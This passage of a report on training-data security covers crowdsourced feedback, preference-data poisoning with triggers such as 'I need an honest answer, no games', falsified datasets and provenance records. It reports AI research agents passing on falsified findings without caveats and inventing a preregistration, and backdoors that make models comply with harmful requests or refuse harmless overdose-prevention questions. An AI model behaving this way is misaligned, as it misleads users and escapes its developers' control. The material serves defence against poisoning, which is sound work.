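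Many projects can't review every contribution. They can hold back a newcomer's first 50 items, say, until someone has looked at them, and then check a random sample of later ones, since a patient attacker may behave well at first. OpenAssistant also delayed part of its volunteers' reward, giving many of the points for a reply only if others ranked it highly.

Finding and removing a contributor's bad data depends on recording who supplied each item. OpenAssistant's moderators had a "Trollboard", which ranked users by the complaints and negative labels they had received. Moderators could delete one message or everything from an account, and deleting a message also meant deleting the replies below it. Deleted messages stayed in the database, marked as deleted, but were left out of the training data.

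Reviewers and moderators had removed 3,422 (4.6%) of the 74,781 messages in a sample. Software that detects toxic language gave the removed messages higher average scores in all six of its categories. The process therefore caught some abuse, but this test would not detect an attacker who writes politely.

### When majority voting works

Suppose that 10% of annotators are malicious and always choose the same wrong answer, while honest annotators are always right. If the developer assigns annotators to items at random, the malicious ones outvote the rest on this share of items:

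```
three votes:  3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³                     = 2.8%
five votes:   10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵  ≈ 0.9%
```

With a single vote per item it would be 10%, so two or four extra votes help a great deal. But the calculation assumes that the malicious annotators are separate people, whose number is hard to increase. Here is what happens if there are 900 honest annotators and one attacker with many accounts:

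| Accounts run by the attacker | Share of all accounts | Items lost with three votes | Items lost with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 450 | 33% | 25.9% | 21.0% |
| 900 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,350 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Once an attacker controls more than half of the accounts, collecting more votes per item makes the attacker more likely to win. If accounts can choose their own tasks, the attacker needs only two accounts to win any item with three votes. Voting must therefore be combined with random assignment and a measure that makes extra accounts harder to create, such as checking identity or payment details.

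Honest people also make mistakes. If they are wrong 20% of the time and always give the same wrong answer as the attackers, a majority of three votes is wrong on 10.4% of items with no attackers and 19.1% with 10% attackers.

Many preferences have no right answer. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*). *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that annotators may also exaggerate their preferences to pull a model towards their own views. If developers remove everyone who often disagrees with the majority, they may lose honest minority opinions along with the manipulators.

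*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes estimating each annotator's reliability and adjusting the training accordingly. But very few public datasets include several people's judgements of the same item, so someone who downloads a dataset usually can't recount the votes or look for accounts that always vote together.

### Poisoned ratings and feedback

Developers train on ratings in several ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. In the older approach, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then uses PPO to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

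Researchers had shown before 2025 that data from crowds and users was open to abuse. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which a 13-billion-parameter model, trained on feedback that was 5% poisoned, agreed to make a false identity card. In *PoisonBench* (2024), Fu, Sharma and colleagues tested 22 models and found that larger ones were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO.

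More recent work has studied the whole training process and attackers with fewer powers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" to some prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever the phrase appeared.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate replies, like any chatbot user. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, such as the claim that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. The attacker gives a thumbs-up whenever the model produces the false statement. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model.

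| Experiment | Bad data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 1.5% of pairs | Complied with 92.8% of harmful requests containing the phrase |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 2% of pairs | Complied with 100% |
| Sanderson and colleagues, reward model and PPO | 5% of pairs | Almost no effect |
| Hillel and colleagues, KTO, invented animals | 10% of 2,000 ratings | Chose the false claim in 65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5% |
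| Hillel and colleagues, KTO, false financial news | 100 ratings added to 10,000 clean ones | Chose the false claim in 73%, up from 34% |
| Hillel and colleagues, DPO, invented animals | 10% of 2,000 pairs | Chose the false claim in 11% |

Although the attack was weak against PPO, it worked on the larger models when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the earlier stage, in which the model imitates example answers. Poisoning the earlier stage alone had almost no lasting effect, because later training on clean ratings suppressed the backdoor. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 examples of refusals (about 22) and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success. A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are dangerous in combination.

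The results for DPO range from 11% to 100%, probably because the attackers had different goals. Sanderson and colleagues tested with the same phrase they had trained on, whereas a false claim about wags has to carry over from the coin-flip prompts to ordinary questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of at most 30% in a smaller DPO experiment. Hillel and colleagues call their DPO and KTO results comparable, which is hard to reconcile with success rates of 11% for DPO and 65% for KTO.

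Multiple-choice tests also make the attack on user feedback look stronger than it would be in conversation. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animals or the financial news, the model gave its usual answers even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were bad. With 5,000 bad ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers. Getting the model to write insecure code was much easier. With 200 bad ratings out of 2,000, it did so in 60% of open-ended solutions. The researchers suggest that strengthening a habit a model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact.

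Voting would be a good defence against the attack by Sanderson and colleagues if outsiders could submit prompts but the developer chose who rated the answers. If three randomly chosen annotators voted on each pair and 10% of annotators were malicious, the attackers would win the vote on only 2.8% of the pairs they had planted. To get wrong answers into 2% of the dataset, they would have to plant about 71% of it.

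Each chatbot answer is usually rated by only one user, so other users' ratings can't outvote an attacker's. The developer can limit how many ratings it uses from each account and ignore ratings where the prompt dictated the reply. The second measure would catch the coin-flip prompts, but it would also discard honest feedback on tasks such as proofreading.

### Crowd workers who use chatbots

Paid workers can also spoil a dataset without meaning harm, by using a chatbot to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed model-written ones. Among those with over five years' experience, 60% had, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them.

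These are shares of researchers, not of answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a large crowdsourcing platform, admitted using them for open-ended questions. The true figure today could be higher, since some people won't admit it and the tools have improved. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

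If workers paid to write text submit a chatbot's instead, it is much less useful to the developer, because it varies less from one worker to the next and can bring another model's errors and biases into the dataset. If several workers use the same chatbot to choose their answers, their votes are no longer independent, even though each account belongs to a different person.

No test reliably detects answers written by chatbots. Among the researchers who had noticed such answers, 64% mentioned a typical AI style and 64% mentioned suspiciously fast work, while only five had used detection software. Many had warned workers against using chatbots, and some had disabled copying and pasting, which makes cheating less convenient but doesn't prevent it. When they found such answers, 57% excluded them and 14% kept them in the data without any special treatment.

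OpenAssistant banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's replies, and it searched for giveaways such as "as a large language model", but this search catches only careless copying. For tasks where human judgement matters, a developer can pay for fewer answers from people it knows and ask some of them to explain their choices in a live conversation.

### Datasets uploaded by strangers

Someone who uploads a whole dataset doesn't have to outvote other contributors to get false data into it. A stranger may have taken over an abandoned account name, and the licence label may be wrong. Even if the account and the licence are in order, the data can still be false.

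Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*Distributed Denial of Science*, July 2026) tested whether AI research agents would notice falsified data. They took public datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made two false versions of each, one contradicting the original finding and one exaggerating it. The real data on police traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in mid-2018, so they invented records up to 2024. Each false version had a description arguing for its false conclusion.

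To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the datasets private on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, and gave the agents a search tool that made the datasets look public. Across 450 runs, they asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to research each topic, without mentioning any dataset.

The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.2% of runs. In 49.6% they reported its false findings without a caveat, which the researchers counted as full success. This rate was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. The agents flagged a problem in only 6.0% of runs, and usually blamed poor methods instead of manipulation. One described a false dataset as preregistered, meaning its creators had published their plan in advance, although the files contained no mention of this.

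In another 450 runs, the researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction to act as a careful, critical scientist. The other added a five-part audit: look for papers that cite the dataset, check its downloads and stars, look for odd statistics, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether someone might have manipulated it.

| Share of runs in which the agent | Ordinary prompt | Scientist instruction | Instruction and audit |
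|---|---|---|---|
| Used the false dataset | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Reported any false result, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Flagged the dataset | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Full success fell to 16.7% with the instruction and to zero with the audit, though with 150 runs the true rate could still be about 2%. The audit also wrongly rejected genuine datasets in three runs, a small drawback given how much protection it provided.

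Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, with an odds ratio of about 648, followed by odd statistics (145), the search for citing papers (33) and the check of downloads and stars (30). The agents based their final rating on these same checks, so the odds ratios reflect how much weight the agents gave each check. The study didn't test any check alone. Downloads and stars deserve the least trust, because three of the four sites count the uploader's own downloads and fake accounts can add stars. Citations are harder to fake, but the developer has to open the paper and confirm that it used this copy, because one agent credited a false dataset with a citation that belonged to the original.

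The agents were analysing data, not choosing it for training, and newer models may do better, but a developer who lets software search for datasets faces much the same problem. Most of the false datasets were altered copies of real ones, so comparing them with the original publishers' versions would have revealed the added rows and changed values.

A dataset can also raise a model's score on a standard test while planting a backdoor. Wu and colleagues built training sets that did both, including one that taught the model to refuse harmless questions about preventing overdoses. In the experiments where they did not alter the test itself, scores rose by 2.3 to 37.3 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on 91.7% to 100% of new inputs that should trigger it. They poisoned between 2% and 10% of the examples.

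A filter for unusual text, set to reject at most 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. It missed them because the poisoned text looked more ordinary than the clean text. Wu and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and didn't measure whether developers would adopt such data. But their results are a good reason not to accept a stranger's dataset just because it improves a test score.

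### Why developers still need crowds

Some data exists only because somebody asked people for it. A newspaper archive, for example, doesn't record which of two answers a reader would find more helpful, or how a Catalan speaker would ask a chatbot for a recipe. OpenAssistant collected both kinds of data, all of which a single company would have had to pay for.

Users also notice problems that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), answers revised with users' feedback fixed more of the problems than answers revised without it, but a model acting as judge tended to prefer the answers revised without it. A developer who replaced its users with an automatic judge would probably lose some of the information users provide.

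Training on the OpenAssistant data gave mixed results. The open model Falcon-40B gained about two points on a set of standard tests, while Pythia-12B's score barely changed. Those tests measure knowledge and reasoning more than conversation, so they may understate the benefit.

An open invitation doesn't bring in everyone, though. English and Spanish dominate the dataset, Spanish because well-known Spanish speakers in the field had publicised the project. Of 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were men and the median age was 26. A developer who wants the judgement of older women, or of Sinhala speakers, will probably have to find and pay them.

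## What restricting sources costs and what openness gives

Most of the safeguards described so far exclude some data, such as an unmonitored wiki, a picture with the wrong checksum or a dataset from a stranger. A developer who applies them strictly ends up with less text and a different kind of text.

### The Comma models

EleutherAI and its partners trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile to find out whether openly licensed text alone could produce a useful model. They trained Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. Filtering had reduced the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or roughly 460 billion tokens, so the developers had to repeat much of it. The longer run went through some sources 16 times.

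They compared Comma mainly with models of the same size and training length whose developers had used unlicensed text. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Average of 11 tests | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
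| MPT | 1 | 54.3 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| StableLM | 1 | 54.0 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 23.1 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 1 | 48.6 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 11.1 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 51.6 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

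Comma v0.1-1T has a slightly higher average than its five rivals and beats all of them on five of the 11 tests. EleutherAI says it did so on over half of the tests, which is true only if StableLM is left out. Comma's lead in the average comes entirely from the two programming tests. Without them it averages 58.9%, about a point behind every rival except RedPajama-INCITE.

Both Comma models fell furthest behind on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They were also weak on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. The developers cite research linking HellaSwag scores to text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs, which are scarce in the Common Pile. Research papers made up about a third of Comma v0.1-1T's training tokens, while openly licensed news made up 0.04% and the recipe site Foodista 0.01%.

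### Newer corpora and the distance to leading models

Comma's closest rivals came out in 2023 and 2024, and web corpora have improved since. For a stricter comparison, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora and averaged the scores on 11 tests. The average was 57% with FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face's filtered web corpus, 50% with Comma's training data and 47% with the English part of Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection. Models trained on the two openly licensed corpora scored lower than those trained on any curated corpus with mixed or unspecified licences, at all four model sizes tested. The gaps generally widened as models grew, so a test on a very small model would understate how much performance is lost by using only openly licensed data.

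A third permissive corpus, MixtureVitae, reached 56%. It adds a lot of mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions, much of it synthetic. But its good average comes almost entirely from two tests where this kind of material helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu leads by 64% to 59%. EleutherAI avoided synthetic text because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. A developer with the same concern couldn't use MixtureVitae's recipe unchanged.

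*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of the same name, which has about 2 trillion tokens, and two small models trained on it. The larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on grammar in many languages (79.7% against 79.9%). It did worse than Gemma on two reasoning tests where guessing would give 50%, scoring 52.6% against 59.4% on short stories and 54.1% against 59.3% on causes. The researchers say that Common Corpus is currently large enough only for small models.

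Apertus, an open model from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, was trained under a looser rule. Its developers used web crawls but removed sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on 15 trillion tokens, averaged 67.5% on tests of general language understanding, compared with 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. On exam questions, Apertus scored 65.2%, compared with 71.9% for OLMo 2, another fully open model with less than half as many parameters.

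Those tests make Apertus look slightly better than it is, because they leave out most of what people now want from a model. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, published after the release of version 1.5 in July 2026, the 70B model was still well behind similarly sized models in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models at its launch. But the company often prefers Apertus for translation, and the canton of Ticino is adopting it for administrative documents. Liip, a digital agency that has tested Apertus against an OpenAI model, warns that such comparisons are not equal, because the commercial product includes software besides the model.

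It is hard to say how much of the performance gap comes from restricting data. Qwen3 8B trained on 18 times as many tokens as Comma v0.1-2T, so its lead reflects data quantity and training method as well as sources. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that giving up some data does affect performance. But a controlled experiment on the data Apertus gave up through opt-outs found almost no loss.

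### Sites that have closed to crawlers

A website's owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) looked at 20 web domains that were among the largest contributors to FineWeb-Edu before opting out, and traced when they began to block AI crawlers. Some blocked the crawler of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as early as 2021, and sites began to block OpenAI's in mid-2023.

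There is no good count of how many publishers have closed, but researchers have estimated the share of text affected:

| Date | Corpus | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C4, an older web corpus | 45% under terms of service that restrict crawling |
| April 2024 | C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | 5–7% of tokens, through robots.txt |
| January 2025 | FineWeb-Edu | 8% of tokens, through robots.txt |
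| January 2025 | Apertus's web data | 8% of English and 4% of other tokens, through robots.txt |

The 45% figure is much higher because many sites restrict crawling in their terms without blocking it technically. The Apertus figures may be too low, since the developers examined only the largest domains and treated a missing robots.txt as permission. All of these figures are nearly two years old, and they were rising at the time.

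Fan and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on all of FineWeb-Edu and another without the blocked sites, using 100 billion tokens each. The first averaged 42.5% on ten general tests and the second 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out, the average was 42.6%. The restricted models did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims worded to deceive a model. The researchers suggest that newspapers probably help a model resist such claims.

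Removing newspapers from a corpus doesn't remove all their news, partly because other sites republish it. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. After the newspaper's own site and the other blocked sites were removed, the share was still 0.267%. The republished text helps the model's scores, but it comes from sites that nobody vetted and that may have altered it. A developer who excludes a publisher for legal reasons can therefore end up with less trustworthy copies of the same articles.

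### Losses that average scores hide

A fixed, restricted corpus is obviously weak on recent events. The Common Pile's curators collected it in late 2024, and most of its books are from before 1929. The experiment by Fan and colleagues offers little reassurance because it hardly tests how well a model would know about something as recent as last month's election. Its news questions came from Reuters articles published since 2021, and its other time-related questions came from edits to Wikipedia.

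Requiring open licences excludes much informal writing, but honouring opt-outs may not. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that block crawlers from FineWeb-Edu, the share of personal blogs rose slightly, probably because few bloggers block crawlers. Few bloggers attach an open licence either, so the Common Pile leaves out most blogs. Its online conversations come largely from programmers and from question-and-answer sites.

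Coverage of languages varies even more:

- The Common Pile focuses on English.
- Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages.
- Schweter and Genêt (2025), in *The German Commons*, offer 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German.
- van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, found 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contained.
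- Apertus covers 1,811 languages, but only by relying on a web crawl.

A rule that admits only licensed archives may leave almost no text in languages such as Romansh or Sinhala. The web offers more text in these languages, but using it carries risks. Hernández-Cano and colleagues filtered for quality only in English and 20 other languages with plenty of text, because the rest had too little text to discard any. As a result, the languages with the fewest readers to notice false pages also got the least filtering.

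Some views are missing from official and commercial archives, but nobody seems to have measured which ones a model loses by training on them. About a fifth of Common Corpus is government, legal and financial text, and its cultural collection is largely books and periodicals at least 80 years old. For example, a council's minutes record that it closed a bus route, but passengers' complaints are more likely to be on a local forum. The old books, by contrast, contain views that most people now reject, and Langlais and colleagues had to build a filter for them.

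### The price of permission

Buyers and sellers of archives rarely publish their prices, so there is no reliable figure for a typical licence. EleutherAI cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote a large model's training data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, at about $3,000 a book, is another rough guide, although it wasn't a licence for future training.

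GPT-NL, a Dutch model from the research institute TNO and two partners, received only €13.5 million from the government, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). At $3,000 a book, that would pay for roughly 5,000 books, or less than a billion tokens. The project instead reached a collective agreement with Dutch publishers. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), TNO announced that the project would get articles from more than 30 news titles and expected them to double its high-quality Dutch data.

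GPT-NL's early results are modest. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that it summarised better than older models such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that news archives and public records, however large, can't supply the open web's range of subjects and styles. The HellaSwag results support that argument.

If more publishers close their sites and sell access instead, large companies will probably gain an advantage. Anthropic was able to pay $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit, over a hundred times GPT-NL's public grant. Volunteer projects can't match that spending. The Dutch agreement suggests that publishers will sometimes make an exception for a public project, but it is only one case.

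### The argument over publishing sources

The argument for keeping a list of training sources secret is that attackers could use it to choose targets. This is clearly true of split-view poisoning, because an attacker has to know which lapsed domains a dataset includes. Carlini and colleagues found theirs in public lists. The argument is much weaker for Wikipedia or GitHub, which any attacker would guess are included. Pliny says he got text into DeepSeek's training data just by planting it on a public code site.

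There is no documented case of a real attacker working from a published list. That isn't strong evidence of safety, since a successful attacker has no reason to announce the attack and a good backdoor is hard to notice.

The argument for publication is that outsiders find what the curator missed. Thiel found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B. Others found Chinese state media in a public web corpus, and hundreds of licence labels that were too permissive. All of them relied on public data or public records about it.

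Smaller discoveries take only a few minutes. EleutherAI's list of openly licensed news sources includes Tasnim, an Iranian agency with close ties to the Revolutionary Guards, and Meduza, an independent Russian outlet. The curators included Tasnim because its licence was open. News is a tiny part of the corpus, and there is no sign that Tasnim's articles harmed the Comma models, but because the corpus is public, outsiders can question the choice and other developers can leave the articles out.

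But none of these outsiders found a planted backdoor, so the claim that openness exposes deliberate poisoning remains plausible but undemonstrated. Publishing a dataset also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it soon. LAION-5B had been public for more than a year when Thiel reported the links. Outsiders can also discover some things about secret data. Without access to Meta's corpus, DFRLab showed that Llama had memorised an article from Russian state media, though it needed a known article to test.

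Publishing data also brings legal risk. Langlais and colleagues list datasets and models that disappeared after complaints, including Books3, the Dutch model GEITje and a widely used set of mathematics problems. Researchers who relied on them could no longer repeat their work. A company that keeps its corpus secret is harder to accuse, so the legal risk falls partly on those who are most open about their data.

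A developer can reduce the conflict by making its mirror first and publishing the list of sources afterwards. Attackers then can't change the copy already collected, and outsiders can still examine the sources. The list will help attackers prepare for the next collection, so the developer has to check new material as carefully as before. Anyone else who downloads from the list also needs the checksums. So far, the benefits of publishing this way are better documented than the harm.

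### Four policies for one developer

Imagine a company with 30 employees that wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The model will answer questions in Dutch and English about local government. The company could follow one of four policies:

| Policy | Risks it lowers | Risks it leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed archives only | Edits by strangers, lapsed domains, most copyright claims | Errors in the archive, intruders at the publisher, text that the supplier planted | Licence fees, too little text, few informal or minority voices |
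| Openly licensed text only | Most copyright claims, obstacles to publishing the corpus | Vandalism on wikis, comments by strangers, false licence labels | Weaker everyday knowledge, heavy repetition |
| Open web with filters | Obvious spam, known propaganda sites, some planted comments | Well-written poison, new propaganda sites, copyright claims | Staff and computing for filtering |
| Filtered web first, vetted data last | The same as the filtered web, and bad data in the final stage | Poison from the web stage, copyright claims | Filtering, plus the vetting of a smaller corpus |

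This company could hardly train on licensed archives alone. It couldn't afford 2 trillion tokens, and Dutch publishers may not have that much text to sell. It could train on far less, but the model would be weaker.

The Common Pile's 460 billion filtered tokens and the 36 billion new Dutch ones, all openly licensed, would cover about a quarter of the planned training. The company would have to train on them four times on average, or add Common Corpus and accept many old books and scanning errors. If the tests by Nezhurina and colleagues are a guide, the average score might be about seven points lower than with a good web corpus. Using only openly licensed text is still the best policy for a company that mainly fears lawsuits or wants to publish its whole corpus.

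Filtered web data gives the best results for the money. The company can respect robots.txt with little loss of general knowledge, although it may lose some medical and tabular facts. It can't rule out poisoning, because even a heavily filtered crawl may contain enough well-written poisoned text for an attack.

For this company, the mixture is probably the best choice. Vetting 40 billion tokens is far more realistic than vetting 2 trillion, and the final stage is a natural place for Dutch council records and licensed news. But the reason to choose it is the quality of the model's answers, since there isn't enough evidence to count it as a defence against poisoning.

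### Whether vetted data should come last

Many developers already save their best data for the end of training, when they reduce the size of each adjustment to the model (the cooldown). Training for Comma v0.1-1T ended with about 38 billion tokens from selected sources. The share of mathematics and code in Apertus's training data rose in stages, and the last stage added Wikipedia.

The evidence that this order improves a model is mixed. In one experiment, EleutherAI trained a model mostly on patents and old books for the first third of training and on the best sources for the last third. It averaged 53.5%, against 53.8% for a model trained with the same settings on an unchanging mixture. That looks like no gain, but the good data at the end may have made up for a poor start, since patents alone were two thirds of the data in the first stage.

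Fan and colleagues added blocked medical sites to the last 100 billion tokens of a 1.7-trillion-token run. Scores on two sets of questions about medicine and science rose, one from 61.4% to 63.0% and the other from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a much shorter run, one score fell slightly and the other rose slightly. The researchers didn't try adding the same medical data at the start, so the gain may come from having the data at all rather than from adding it late. Adding news sites late did not improve answers about Reuters articles.

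The evidence on poisoning is indirect. Later training on clean data only slowly weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, and it failed to remove the one that Hu and colleagues planted with a much larger dose of poison. But Waight and colleagues found that a small amount of state media at the end of training shifted a model's political answers. If late data has that much influence, it makes sense to guard the final stage of training most carefully, even if that doesn't repair earlier damage.

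However, high-quality data has not necessarily been vetted. Wikipedia and its sister projects supplied 15% of Comma's cooldown data, and the question-and-answer network StackExchange supplied another 15%. The public can write to both, and a false statement that an attacker places in either may influence the model more than the same statement in an ordinary crawl. Developers who save selected data for the end of training should therefore start with that data when they check recent edits and contributors.

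Nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment, training two models on the same poisoned web text and the same vetted text in opposite orders. Apertus is a partial substitute. Hernández-Cano and colleagues added a small set of synthetic poisoned examples to its training data for research and published the set. In the 70B model, these examples appeared only during the first 9 trillion tokens, and another 6 trillion followed. The team also released copies of the model from different points in training, so outsiders can test whether the planted behaviour took hold and how quickly it faded.

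## Recording sources so that others can check them

Outsiders can run that test on Apertus because its developers recorded which models were trained on the planted examples and when. Every developer needs the same information about every source, because people often discover problems long after training.

### What to record

Suppose the company that is building a model for Dutch local government licenses a regional newspaper's archive. Its entry for one article could look like this, with invented names and shortened checksums:

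```
item               courier-88213
source             Example Courier, article 88213, sent by the publisher
published          1998-06-12
collected          2026-03-05 02:14 UTC
licence evidence   contract EC-07, clause 4, signed 2025-11-03 (copy on file)
accepted because   few other sources cover council meetings in this region
original checksum  9c1f
processing         extract-text 2.3     result 4be0
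                   quality-filter 1.1   kept, score 3.4
                   deduplicate 5.0      kept, dropped copy blog-771
dataset versions   council-news 2026.03 to 2026.10
```

A separate log connects the dataset versions to the models:

```
model        started from   trained on                 passes
civic-1      nothing        council-news 2026.02       4
civic-2      nothing        council-news 2026.03       4
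civic-chat   civic-2        council-questions 1.0      1
```

The collection time has to be when somebody fetched the data from the source. For a page from Common Crawl, this is when the crawler visited it, which may be years before the developer downloaded the release.

Developers often don't record why they accepted a source. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that nobody can contest a choice without knowing the reasons for it, and that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look orderly. It is therefore best for software to write most of the entry during collection and for the person who approves the source to add the reason the same day.

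### A break-in at the newspaper

In November 2026 the newspaper tells its customers that from 2 March to 9 March an intruder with a stolen password could edit any article. The newspaper then locked the intruder out and restored its archive from a backup made on 1 March. The developer now has to find out what it received while the intruder had access.

1. It searches its entries for articles that came from the newspaper between 2 and 9 March. There are 6,200 of them, out of 410,000, all published before March. The publication date doesn't help to narrow the search, since the intruder could have edited an article from 1998. If the newspaper had changed the password without restoring the archive, every article collected since 2 March would be suspect.
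2. The newspaper sends the same 6,200 articles again from its backup. The checksums of 6,163 match the originals that the developer received in March, so those are cleared. An employee reads the other 37. In 24 of them, the newspaper had corrected its own mistakes that week. The other 13 contain an added sentence recommending a particular building firm for council contracts.
3. The processing records show that a model had written 20 question-and-answer pairs from five of the altered articles. These pairs are in the dataset council-questions 1.0.
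4. The altered articles are in every version of council-news since 2026.03, so the developer looks up those versions in the training log. It had trained civic-2 on one of them. It then built civic-chat from civic-2 and trained it on the 20 pairs, so civic-chat is affected in two ways. The older model, civic-1, is not affected.

The developer should in any case remove the altered text by issuing new versions that contain the clean articles and a record of the removal. This protects future models but doesn't change existing ones.

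For those, targeted testing is the sensible next step, because the developer knows what the intruder wanted. It can ask civic-1 and civic-2 a few hundred questions about builders and compare how often each recommends the firm. Civic-2 was trained on 13 altered articles four times each, or 52 times in total. That is reassuring, because 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor in the gibberish experiments, though a preference for an obscure firm may need fewer. The 20 pairs are a bigger worry, since one document was enough to make the model believe 8% of the false facts in the fine-tuning experiment.

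If only civic-chat recommends the firm, the developer can rebuild it from civic-2 with clean pairs, which takes little compute. If civic-2 also recommends the firm, the developer can train it further on examples that correct the preference, or retrain it. Retraining takes less compute if the log also records the order of the data, because the developer can restart from the last copy of the model saved before training reached the first altered article.

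The decision would be harder if the newspaper had no backup, because nobody would know which of the 6,200 articles had changed or what to test for. Retraining without any of them might then be worth the money for a model that gives advice on public contracts.

Here is what goes wrong if one part of the records is missing:

| Missing field | What the developer can't do | What it has to do instead |
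|---|---|---|
| Source | Find the newspaper's articles | Search the text for the newspaper's name and miss articles without it |
| Collection time | Narrow the search to one week | Treat all 410,000 articles as suspect |
| Licence evidence | Find out what help the contract obliges the newspaper to give | Rely on the newspaper's goodwill |
| Original checksum | Clear the unaltered articles | Compare 6,200 texts, or throw them all away |
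| Processing steps | Find the 20 pairs | Leave them in, or drop the whole dataset |
| Dataset version | Tell which releases contain the altered articles | Inspect every release |
| Model's training data | Tell which models are affected | Test all of them |

If the original checksum is missing, the developer might be able to compute it again from the original files, if it kept them. It usually can't recover a missing collection time.

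### Formats for these records

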